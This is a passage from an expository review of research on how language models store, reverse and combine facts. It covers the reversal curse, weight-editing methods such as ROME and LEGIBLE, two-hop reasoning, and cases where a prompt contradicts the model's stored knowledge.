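People also find it harder to recall things backwards. Berglund and colleagues give the alphabet and memorized poems as examples, though they know of no effect in people as stark as the one in their models. Someone who read last week that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* might not recall his name when asked who composed it, but would probably recognize it in a list.

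Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights on the name-first and description-first celebrity facts. For name-first facts, the models scored at most 4% when the question gave the description and asked for the name. They scored 65–78% when the question also listed four names to choose from.

On this evidence, the models had learned something in training that they could use to answer the reversed question, but they could not retrieve it from the description alone. This also helps explain why scores were near zero in Lampinen and colleagues' test, which left the candidate names out of the question. Lin and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly backward recall, and that the models understand that the two orders are equivalent.

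A list of names also lets a model answer without reversing anything, by recalling the description that goes with each name and checking which one matches. The models seem to have done roughly this. When the researchers asked them to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name, even if the question had begun with a description.

For description-first facts, this habit lowered the models' accuracy on questions with options. They scored 85–94% when asked for the name without options, but 22–31%, about the same as guessing, when they had four names to choose from. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed *Abyssal Melodies* and then chose him over Hawthorne. It had started from a name, and its training had not taught it to get from a name to a description.

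The first result, where models recognized an answer they couldn't recall, is compatible with belief as we know it in people. The second looks much more like a stored rule that works only when triggered in the right way, because a person who can name the composer unaided can also pick the name out from among three others.

### Reversal after a weight edit

A fact edited into a model with ROME can hold in only one direction. Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, repeated the method's best-known edit, mainly in GPT-2. This edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The edited model wrote fluently about the tower's new surroundings whenever the prompt named the tower. But it wrote about the Colosseum when the prompt described a famous tower in Rome, and it still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris when the prompt asked about Paris. Thibodeau found the same pattern in many other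 edits and concluded that changing the reverse relation would need a second edit.

This is what ROME's formula predicts, since an edit affects only questions that produce a key like the edited subject's. In the Sunak edit, that subject is the United Kingdom. The question "Which country's government does Rishi Sunak head?" contains Sunak's name but not the UK's, so it produces a different key. The edited layer therefore gives almost the same output as before the edit, and the new fact stored in the weights isn't retrieved.

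Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured this systematically in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, and later added newer models. One of their edits made Paris the capital of England. They asked the edited model what the capital of England is, and also whether it is Paris. They kept only edits where the unedited model had given the old answers, in this case "London" and "no". These are the percentages for LLaMA-3 8B.

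| Method | Recalls the edited fact | Answers the reversed question | Agrees with the reversed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.7 | 0.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| IKE (new fact and examples in the prompt) | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

The calculated edits did far better when the model only had to agree with the reversed statement. Xu and colleagues don't explain this in terms of keys, but the reason may be that "Is the capital of England Paris?" contains "Paris", the edited subject. The key could then match, and the model could check the fact in the direction in which the edit stored it. If so, the model got around the reversal in the same way as Lin and colleagues' models did when they had a list of names.

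The reversed question in this benchmark is also harder than a pure test of reversal should be. "Paris is the capital of England" implies that England has Paris as a capital, but it rules out London only if England has just one capital. The model has to make that assumption and give up a fact it already stored. The invented celebrities in Berglund and colleagues' study raised no such conflict. The near-zero scores for weight edits still seem to reflect a failure to reverse, because most edits did not make the new answer any more probable than before.

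The same conflict probably explains why IKE scored only 51.8%, even though models reverse invented facts almost perfectly from the prompt. In most of IKE's failures, the model gave the old answer. For example, after an edit that made Hoagy Carmichael the writer of the song *Tainted Love*, the model still named Ed Cobb, the real writer, when asked who wrote it. IKE's retain examples may add to the problem, because a reversed question starts from a different subject and the model may treat it as one that the new fact doesn't affect.

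### What left-to-right training leaves out

The most common explanation for the reversal curse is the training objective. Most language models learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it. If A always comes before B, training improves the model's predictions of B from A but never has it predict A from B. According to Berglund and colleagues, a gradient update on "A is B" makes only those changes that help predict B now, even though it would make sense for the update to change how the model represents B as well as A.

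Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work this out for a model with a single attention layer. Let Y(A, B) be the stored number that determines how far seeing B raises the score of A as an answer, and let w be the attention that the model pays to the token it sees. In the simplest case, where only that token matters, a candidate X has the score wY(X, B) when the model sees B. Left-to-right training on "A is B" minimizes L = −log p(B | A), and the gradient is

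∂L/∂Y(X, A) = w(p(X | A) − 1) if X is B, and wp(X | A) for any other X.

A training step therefore raises Y(B, A) and lowers Y(C, A) for every other token C. The reversed question depends on Y(A, B), which does not change because its second token is B. If all the numbers start at zero, the model can learn to predict B from A with certainty, while A remains no more likely than any other token given B.

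A masked model learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. If the blank covers A, the model has to predict A from B, and the same calculation now raises Y(A, B). B comes after the blank in the training sentence but before it in the reversed question, so it isn't obvious that what the model learns from one order should apply to the other. Jeon and colleagues point out that in most current models a token's position affects how much attention it gets (w), not what the model has stored about it (Y). The model can therefore use the same stored number for both orders.

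They tested this by changing only how a one-layer model encodes position. All versions trained on one order, in sequences of ten tokens, and scored at least 98% in that order. When tested in the other order, the model scored 11.5% with an encoding that mixes position into the stored information, 43.1% with the encoding most current models use, and 99.8% with one that keeps the match between blank and token intact and only adjusts it for distance. A left-to-right model scored zero on the same test.

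Masked diffusion language models use this kind of training on a large scale and write by filling in a blank text step by step. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of them and three left-to-right models on facts stated in one direction. These are the percentages of correct answers on T-REx, a set of facts on many subjects.

| Model | Type | Trained direction | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3 | 81.5 |
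| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left to right | 87.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Left to right | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The reversal curse seen in GPT-3 still affects a recent small model built for reasoning. However, answers were limited to 32 tokens, which left little room to reason. Dream began as a left-to-right model, which Jeon and colleagues suggest might account for its lower score.

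How a model is trained affects reversal more than its architecture does. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested GLM, which can be trained either to fill in blanks or to predict the next token, on the celebrity data. After training on blanks, the 2-billion-weight version reversed 88% of facts and the 10-billion-weight version reversed 74%. Both scored zero after training on next-token prediction. They also changed Llama's attention during fine-tuning so that it could learn from the words on both sides of a blank, which raised its score by about 70 points. A simpler repair is to train on text in reverse order as well as in the usual order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that this does far better on reversal than standard training with the same amount of computation.

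### One reversible fact or two separate ones

A model that passes a reversal test after such a repair might store the fact once, in a form that works in both directions, or store each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, argue that it stores them separately. They trained BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, and Gemma 3 4B, a left-to-right model. For Gemma, they put a copy of each text with blanks in it before the full text. Most facts appeared in both directions during training, but the test facts appeared in only one. On the celebrity data, BERT reversed 86.4% of the test facts and Gemma reversed 45.0%.

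They then repeated the training without blanking out A, the answer to the reversed question, and both models' scores fell to zero. Seeing A and B together from both sides was not enough, and the models had to be trained to produce A.

Next, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the models' internal states just before each answer. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, whereas we might expect them to be more alike than the states for unrelated facts if both directions drew on one record. They also trained a simple classifier to recognize the step from a fact's state to its reverse's state. In Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact, and in BERT it mostly confused it with a step to another fact about the same thing.

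This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge, so it might have missed a more complicated link between the two directions. They also examined the model's states just before it answers, when it is about to output B in one case and A in the other. Those states could differ even if the model had used the same record a few layers earlier.

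(The models had not simply learned that A and B go together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never answered "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than. This matters because many relations don't reverse so simply, and a model that concluded from "Alice admires Bob" that Bob admires Alice would be no better integrated.)

A more direct test is to edit a fact in one direction and check whether the reverse changes too. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, did this with a version of ROME for LLaDA, using Xu and colleagues' benchmark. LLaDA favoured the new answer to 22.4% of the reversed questions before any edit and 22.5% after an edit in the forward direction. Adding an edit for the reverse direction raised this to 42.0%, and fitting both edits to many partly blanked versions of the sentence raised it to 63.2%.

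Guo and colleagues also measured how much of the installed change each question activates, the fraction s in ROME's formula. With only the forward edit, a reversed question activated 0.08 of the change, compared with about 0.6 for a rewording of the original. With a reverse edit, it activated 0.56.

This is compatible with Jeon and colleagues' finding that LLaDA often reverses a fact after training in one direction. Masked training on "A is B" sometimes hides A, so the model also learns to predict A from B, whereas Guo and colleagues' forward edit trained the model only to predict B. All three experiments indicate that models of this kind learn the reverse when, and only when, something makes them produce A from B.

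Storing a fact as two separate records is compatible with promiscuity, Stich's test, because each record could serve as a premise in any reasoning that called for it. Separate records are a bigger problem for holism, because nothing guarantees that they will change together. If you learn that Pfeiffer isn't Cruise's mother, you also stop thinking that he is her child, without being told separately. A model with two records would need a second correction, and until it got one, its answer would depend on which of the two people the question named. The edited GPT-2 had much the same problem, since it put the Eiffel Tower in Rome when asked about the tower and in Paris when asked about Paris.

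It also means that a good reversal score after bidirectional training is weaker evidence of integration than it appears. The model may just have learned both answers, like the model in the earlier example whose engineer installed twenty consequences of a new prime minister.

In some models, however, an edit to the weights does carry over to the reversed fact. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models from scratch on synthetic networks of related facts, and found that their internal representations developed a bilinear structure. In this structure, a relation acts as a matrix M that links a subject s to an object o through the product sᵀMo. Since sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs, the transposed matrix represents the reverse relation. When Kim and colleagues edited one fact, the change spread to its reverse and to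 other facts that depended on it, but only in models with the bilinear structure. Models trained on ordinary text may well lack this structure, which would fit the near-zero scores after ROME edits to LLaMA-3.

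## Whether the fault lies in the weights or in how facts are written there

If the format view is right, models combine facts edited into their weights poorly only because of how training writes them there, and a better way of writing them should fix this. Edits are a poor first test of this view because a new fact, such as Sunak being prime minister, conflicts with an old one, whereas facts about invented people have no old facts to conflict with.

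### Facts learned apart and facts learned together

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 chains of two facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city named Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers about these facts, with 30 wordings of each.

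For 450 of the chains, the training text also included the two-hop question, which asks for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, and gave answers both with and without written reasoning. This let the models practise combining facts. For the other 243 chains, the training text included only the individual facts, and the two facts in a chain never appeared in the same document.

The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them in writing. But when they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance on the 243 chains they had not practised. Llama and Qwen did not even lean slightly towards the right city, giving it about as much probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

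Balesni and colleagues tried two fixes. One forced the model to store the first fact of each chain in earlier layers than the second, which should have removed the timing problem that Biran and colleagues described. The other rewarded the model during training for having the spouse's name available partway through the network, which it learned to do for the chains it was trained on but not for new ones. Neither fix enabled the model to answer the two-hop questions, so the order of storage can't be the whole problem.

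Llama 3 8B did answer some of the two-hop questions immediately after fine-tuning on documents that each contained both facts of a chain. It also did so without any fine-tuning when the prompt stated both facts among those of ten other chains.

The result for shared documents is weaker evidence of inference than it looks. As Balesni and colleagues point out, a document about Russ, Hay and Showing trains the model to predict "Showing" after "Russ", so the model may have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing without combining the two facts. Accuracy fell when facts about three other chains separated the two facts, and it fell to chance with ten, although the model still gave the right answers more probability than random ones.

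A later version of the paper adds a mixed case, in which the model already knows one of the two facts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 small sets of facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and knew about 65% of the real ones, such as that Martin Odersky created Scala. Without written reasoning, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It can't have memorised these answers, since no text connects Nadia with Odersky.

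This result surprised Balesni and colleagues, and it rules out the simplest explanation of the earlier failure, that a fine-tuned fact can never serve as a premise. They suggest that the failure arises because the bridge entity has to serve as both an output and an input. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" trains the network to produce "Hay" as output, but finding Hay's birthplace requires Hay in the form of an input, and the two forms may not match. When a model writes out its reasoning, it produces the word "Hay" and then reads it as input, which removes the mismatch.

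*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measured how much two-hop information models of different sizes can learn. It found evidence that models have to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without written reasoning. Ordinary training data mentions Scala and its creator in many settings, so a model may have stored that fact more than once. That would explain why known facts work better as second hops, though this is a guess.

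Models have also become much better at combining facts they learned in ordinary training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, without written reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of a set of two-hop questions about real facts, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of three-hop questions this way. So it seems unlikely that facts fail to combine just because they are in the weights, but this doesn't explain what is wrong with facts added by fine-tuning.

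### What goes wrong at the bridge

Shi looked for the answer inside fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, using edits and questions from MQuAKE.

Shi first separated two kinds of questions that benchmarks usually score together. If the edited fact is the last hop, a model can answer correctly just by repeating the new object, as with He and colleagues' six-layer edits. The fine-tuned models got 81–89% of these questions right. Because 241 of the 300 questions in the main test of Qwen2.5-7B were of this kind, a good overall score is weak evidence that a model can combine facts. Shi therefore collected 213 questions in which the new object is only a bridge to the answer. For example, one edit makes Portugal the country where gelato originated, and the question asks for that country's capital.

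The fine-tuned models recalled 97–100% of the new facts, and before the edit they had known 86–91% of the facts needed for the second hop. But they answered only 30% of the 213 questions correctly. The unedited models had answered 51–54% of the same chains correctly with their original facts, so fine-tuning lowered their accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

Many of the wrong answers were the bridge entity itself. After an edit that placed a band called the Fireballs in England, Qwen2.5-7B named "England" as the head of state of the band's country. In other cases the model answered from the old fact, and gave Rome as the capital of the country gelato comes from.

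Shi then tested whether these models could still do the second hop if they had the right bridge entity to start from. For the gelato question, the test goes like this:

1. Run the unedited model on the sentence "This is about Portugal" and record the hidden state at "Portugal" in one of the middle layers.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the question about gelato, up to the same layer.
3. Replace the hidden state at the end of the phrase "the country where gelato originated" with the recorded one, and let the remaining layers run normally.

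The replacement supplies no information about capitals, so it wouldn't help if fine-tuning had destroyed the model's ability to recall a country's capital.

The replacement raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% on questions written as unfinished sentences, whichever of several unsuccessful training methods had installed the fact. Before any edit, the model had scored 51% on such questions. The other two models also recovered to about their original level, reaching 35–45% and 45–51%. When Shi inserted the old entity or an unrelated one instead, accuracy was at most 20%.

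The recovery was incomplete. Inserting the right entity into the unedited Qwen2.5-7B gave 68%, so fine-tuning probably does some further damage, but most of the damage seems to be at the bridge.

In a separate test on the unedited Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, inserting the entity in layers 2 to 10 also helped, but inserting it in late layers did not, much as Biran and colleagues' work would predict. Shi also compared the hidden state at the bridge phrase with the model's usual states for the old and new entities. At layer 24, it was closer to the new entity in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning. So in most cases, a model that had learned to answer "Portugal" still represented gelato's country as Italy when a question used that country as an intermediate step.

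### Training the bridge directly

Shi's remedy, a method named LEGIBLE, trains the model to have the right state at the bridge. It minimizes

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep).

L_LM is the ordinary training loss on a sentence stating the new fact and six paraphrases of it. The second term is

L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖².

Here, s is the subject (gelato), o is the new object (Portugal), and d(s) is a phrase that describes the object without naming it, such as "the country of origin of gelato". The vector h_t(d(s)) is the hidden state at the end of that phrase in layer t of the model being trained. The vector e_t(o) is the unedited model's hidden state at "Portugal" in "This is about Portugal". L_read is zero when the two vectors are identical and grows with the distance between them.

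L_keep uses the same kind of distance to penalize any change in the model's states for the countries of origin of three other subjects, such as other foods. The number w sets how much the two added terms count, and Shi used 3. Layer t is the layer by which the second hop has finished using the bridge (layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B).

The model generates the descriptive phrases itself, and the training data contain no multi-hop questions. LEGIBLE therefore differs from training on inferences drawn in context, which can succeed because the training data include the answers.

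This table gives the percentage of the 213 questions that each model answered correctly. The last column gives the percentage of facts about similar subjects that Qwen2.5-7B still got right after the edit. The CaKE method adds practice questions about each new fact to the training data.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Similar facts kept (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 | – |
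| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 | 98 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 | 66 |

With LEGIBLE, the model combined new facts better than it had combined facts it already knew. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE scored 78%, compared with 61% for the model's own knowledge and 38% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The scoring is generous, because an answer counts if the right name appears anywhere in the output for either of two phrasings. But under stricter scoring, which also rejects any output that names the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE still scored highest on Qwen2.5-7B, with 50% compared with 35% for the model's own knowledge and 15% for fine-tuning. It also did about as well on the three-quarters of questions that did not repeat one of its training phrases.

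Several controls suggest that the form of the bridge explains the gain. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 30% with w at 0 to 51% at 0.1 and 71% at 3. When Shi kept everything else the same but trained the bridge towards the direction that makes the network output "Portugal", accuracy was only 22–23% across the three models. Across 18 versions of the training on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy correlated at 0.95 with how consistently the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one.

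Shi argues that an edited fact could combine better with other facts than one learned in ordinary training because ordinary training also leaves many facts in a form suited to output. To test this, Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, adding no new information, and then asked two-hop questions whose second relation had not appeared in the LEGIBLE training. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. Part of the weakness that Detkov and colleagues found in stored knowledge may therefore also come from its form.

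The AlphaEdit result poses a problem for the context view's claim about weight edits. AlphaEdit doesn't train the bridge, yet its edits combined almost as well as the model's original facts. It writes into the early layers that process the subject's name, and most of these questions name the edited subject. When only the second hop was edited, so that the question never named the edited subject, AlphaEdit scored 6–12%, as ROME's key formula would lead us to expect. Calculated edits can therefore affect the model's inferences, but only in some kinds of question.

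Fine-tuning and LEGIBLE both put the new fact in the weights, but fine-tuning scored 30% and LEGIBLE scored 71%. So the weights can hold a new fact in a form that supports at least one further step of inference. This strongly supports the format view and is evidence against the claim that weight changes spread poorly however they are made.

But it falls short of the refutation described earlier, which would need new facts in the weights to combine as well as facts in the prompt do. Shi's main comparison is instead with the model's own knowledge. LEGIBLE raised Llama-3-8B's score from 17% to 49% on Balesni and colleagues' questions about fictional people and real things. The model scored 67% when the question named the real thing directly.

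This work has other limits. The experiments come from a recent preprint by one author, cover models of at most 14 billion weights, and mostly use two-hop questions. They also assume that the model already knows the bridge entity, so they don't solve Balesni and colleagues' hardest case, in which both facts are new. LEGIBLE changed about a third of the facts about similar subjects in Qwen2.5-7B, far more than AlphaEdit did. Its loss also doesn't train reversals, which would start from Portugal instead of gelato.

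The method also targets promiscuity more than holism. If the model had separately stored the sentence that Carrie Johnson is the prime minister's wife, that sentence would remain after the edit and could conflict with the new fact.

### Writing the consequences in one by one

Other repairs keep the form of the edited fact but add more facts to the weights. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this using logical rules. The method searches Wikidata for regular patterns, such as that a father's spouse is usually the mother, and has the language model judge which hold generally. Suppose an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. Under the rule, Alice's mother should be Carol's spouse, so the program asks the model who Carol's spouse is, gets the answer "Mary", and adds the fact that Mary is Alice's mother.

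This works well for consequences that the rules cover. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, it raised the score for logical generalization on RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7%. The score on questions that combine the edited fact with another fact rose much less, from 34.3% to 37.4%, though it rose by about 14 points when the edits were made by fine-tuning. We would expect roughly this pattern if most of the benefit came from having the right items on the list.

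Hase and colleagues point out that some changes have no definite consequences, which is a problem for the rules too. If A and B become siblings, A's father could become B's father, or B's could become A's. Dong and colleagues store both possibilities and leave the choice to the user. A person would normally decide by thinking about how the two came to be siblings, which the rule can't do.

A longer list of edits also raises the risk of damage to other facts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Because these rates are so similar, the changes to related facts are no sign that the model integrated the edits.

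Huang and colleagues' own editor uses rules to list the consequences of an edit, then calculates all the changes together. It penalizes changes that would disturb facts that should be preserved, and it rejects an edit if the planned changes seem unlikely to produce the right answers. They report gains of at least 7% on both kinds of fact. This is a more careful way to install a list of consequences, but the rules still have to identify those consequences first.

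CaKE comes closer to teaching the model to use a fact. For each edit, another language model writes multi-step practice questions that require the new fact, and the edited model trains on them. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall multi-hop score in Shi's tests from 71% to 75%, but the gain came entirely from questions whose answers were already in the training text. On the 213 bridge questions, CaKE did no better than plain fine-tuning. The model seems to have learned the practised answers rather than how to use the fact elsewhere.

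Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, train on the new fact alone but select which weights to change. Before an edit about the football manager Fernando Santos, they give the model a multi-hop question about him and the same question about Lionel Messi. They estimate how much each connection in the network contributes to the difference between the answers, keep the few thousand that contribute most, and train only those parts. On GPT-J, this method scored 59.3% on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, compared with 56.3% for CaKE and 23.2% for ROME.

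This method doesn't write a fact's consequences into the weights, but it needs a multi-hop question about the fact to make the edit. We don't know how well the edit works for questions that use other parts of the network. The scores also pool questions in which the new object is the bridge to the answer with those in which it is the answer, so they may overstate how well the model combines facts.

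### Learning how to make facts spread

It would be better to learn once how to edit any fact into the weights so that the model also infers its consequences. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) tries to do this by extending MEND, in which a second network adjusts an ordinary fine-tuning step. In training, the second network changes the gradient for a new fact, and the changed gradient is used to update the language model. The language model then answers questions about the fact's consequences, and its errors are used to improve the second network. After training, the second network has to handle new facts without seeing any questions about them.

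They tested the method on short stories about invented people. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the US, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model had to answer questions such as which currency his birth country uses. Some tests used countries or other real things that had not appeared in the second network's training, some used new relations (such as currency), and some used both. These are the percentages of correct answers for a 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5.

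| Method | Familiar things and relations | New things | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| Story in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

When the entities and relations were familiar, the weight change worked as well as the prompt, which is another sign that models can draw inferences from facts in their weights. But when both were new, it lost most of its advantage over the other weight changes, while the prompt lost little.

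Liu and colleagues also tried a second network about twenty times as large, trained on over seven times as many examples, but this didn't close the gap. Accuracy rose to 98.5% when the things and relations were familiar, but was still only 17.8% when both were new. Much of what the second network learned must have been specific to the things and relations it had practised on. What it learned is more general than a list of consequences for one fact, but much less general than the inferential promiscuity Stich described.

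Shi also tried LEGIBLE on these stories, with a larger Qwen2.5 model. LEGIBLE raised accuracy from 8% to 34% on one set of questions and from 4% to 21% on a harder set. The models and their preparation differ too much for a close comparison, but putting the facts in the prompt probably still works much better here.

Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, avoid the problem by leaving the facts out of the weights. They train a model to reason in writing from edited facts, and when someone asks a question, a search program puts the relevant fact in the prompt. The skill carries over to facts the model never trained on. This approach may be more practical, but it doesn't try to make the weights themselves hold usable new facts.

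### Prompts as temporary weight changes

The contrast between prompts and weights can also look less deep mathematically. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a prompt's effect on one block of a network (an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network) exactly equals the effect of a small change to the block's weights.

Take a single token of a question. Let a be the output of attention at that token without the new sentence in the prompt, and a′ the output with it. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying this output by a matrix W. We want a change ΔW that gives the same result without the sentence, so that (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The smallest such change is

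ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa).

To check it, multiply by a. The factor aᵀa cancels, which leaves ΔW a = W(a′ − a), and adding Wa gives Wa′.

Like ROME's edit, this change is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. ROME's formula becomes the same one if we set C to the identity matrix, k\* to a and v\* to Wa′. However, ROME changes the second matrix of the feed-forward network, whereas this changes the first. In a full transformer, the equivalent change also includes an added vector. Dherin and colleagues checked the result numerically in a ten-layer network, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

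For any one question, then, some change to the weights would have exactly the same effect as the prompt. An opponent of the context view could reasonably conclude that nothing about weights in general prevents the right inference.

But the formula contains a and a′, which depend on the question as well as the prompt, so each question needs a different ΔW, as does each token within a question. Suppose W is the identity matrix and the prompt moves the attention output for one question from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The equivalent weight change adds the first component of any input to the second. Now suppose the prompt moves the output for another question from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The first weight change does nothing to (0, 1), so this question needs a different one. A single matrix could handle both questions, but it would also determine what happens to every other input, whether or not the prompt would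 have had that effect.

An editing method such as ROME must fix one weight change before anyone asks a question, and other questions receive only a fraction s of that change, determined by their keys. For the weight change that matches a prompt, s is always 1, because that change is computed from the question's own key.

The theorem also holds for networks with random weights and for prompts that contain nonsense, so it can't explain why trained models draw sensible conclusions from their prompts. These changes are a different description of what attention already does. A model doesn't compute them, and they disappear when the prompt is removed.

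Dherin and colleagues looked for a fixed change to the weights that would replace a prompt for many questions. They calculated the exact changes for up to 100 sample questions and found the single matrix that best matched all of them. As the sample grew, the results on new questions approached those with the prompt. However, they tested a one-layer network that fitted linear functions to numbers. A language model would need a fixed change that worked for questions about Sunak's wife, his party, Stonehenge and the meeting room, and the experiment doesn't show whether such a change exists.

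## What happens when the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

When a prompt names Nolvar as the capital of Fyldros, an invented country, nothing the model has stored contradicts it. But if the prompt places Paris in Italy, the model's weights still store the fact that Paris is in France. The model then has to set that fact aside and keep using others, including many about Paris.

*MIRAGE* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with both contradicted and wholly new facts, and Fyldros comes from it. The paper reports that when models got contradicted facts wrong, they mostly answered from outdated memory. For wholly new facts, they had no stored answer to use, and models that missed the supplied fact made something up.

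Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. In their account, the model must set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France (contextual override) but still use the stored fact that the tower is in Paris (selective retrieval). Always relying on the prompt, or always relying on stored knowledge, meets only one of these demands.

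### What should change if Paris were in Italy

| Stored fact | Under the supposition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Changes | The premise contradicts it |
| The Eiffel Tower is in France | Changes | The tower is in Paris, and nothing has moved it |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | Stays | The premise concerns only which country Paris is in |
| Lyon is in France | Stays | The premise doesn't concern Lyon |
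| People in Paris pay in euros | Stays | Italy uses the euro too |
| Paris is the capital of France | Undetermined | France would presumably need another capital, but the premise doesn't say which |
| Most Parisians speak French | Undetermined | It depends on how and when Paris became Italian |

The undetermined rows are examples of the problem Hase and colleagues raised, and some benchmarks include such cases. As an example of one question type, Yamin and colleagues ask what language people would speak in Paris if it were in Spain. But most people in South Tyrol, which is in Italy, speak German, so a model that answered "French" might have reasoned correctly.

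The clear cases also differ in what they test. A model can answer "Italy" to the Eiffel Tower question by copying from the prompt. Naming the head of government of the country where the tower stands would be harder, because the model has to use a stored fact, then the premise, then another stored fact. The currency question tests nothing, because the answer is the same for France and Italy. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* notes that models can get real questions right by this kind of luck, for example when a former president and the current one share the attribute being asked about.

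### Overriding one fact while using others

Yamin and colleagues tested large models on yes-or-no questions about causes. The table shows approximate accuracy for GPT-4o, with and without written reasoning, and for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. Guessing would score 50%.

| The premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause damage to infrastructure? | 90–100% |
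| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often rely on stored knowledge alone, though they also describe the answers as alternating between the stored fact and the premise. Accuracy near 50% doesn't show how often each happened, because guessing would produce the same score. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been reasonable. The prompt asked whether one event "logically" causes another and invited the model to extrapolate beyond the given context, and someone who had just read that rain expands deserts might still doubt that it helps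 cacti.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90%, but improved it only slightly when the prompt contradicted stored knowledge. To find out why, the researchers trained small networks from scratch on invented facts until the networks could answer two-hop questions they had never seen. The researchers then fine-tuned these networks to answer such questions given a premise. The premise replaced the first fact in the chain in a third of the examples, replaced the second in another third, and was irrelevant to the question in the rest.

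The networks first learned to repeat whatever entity the premise mentioned. This works when the premise replaces the second fact, as in the Eiffel Tower question. But they never learned when the premise mattered, so they never did well on questions where it was irrelevant, even though those questions needed only stored facts they had already mastered.

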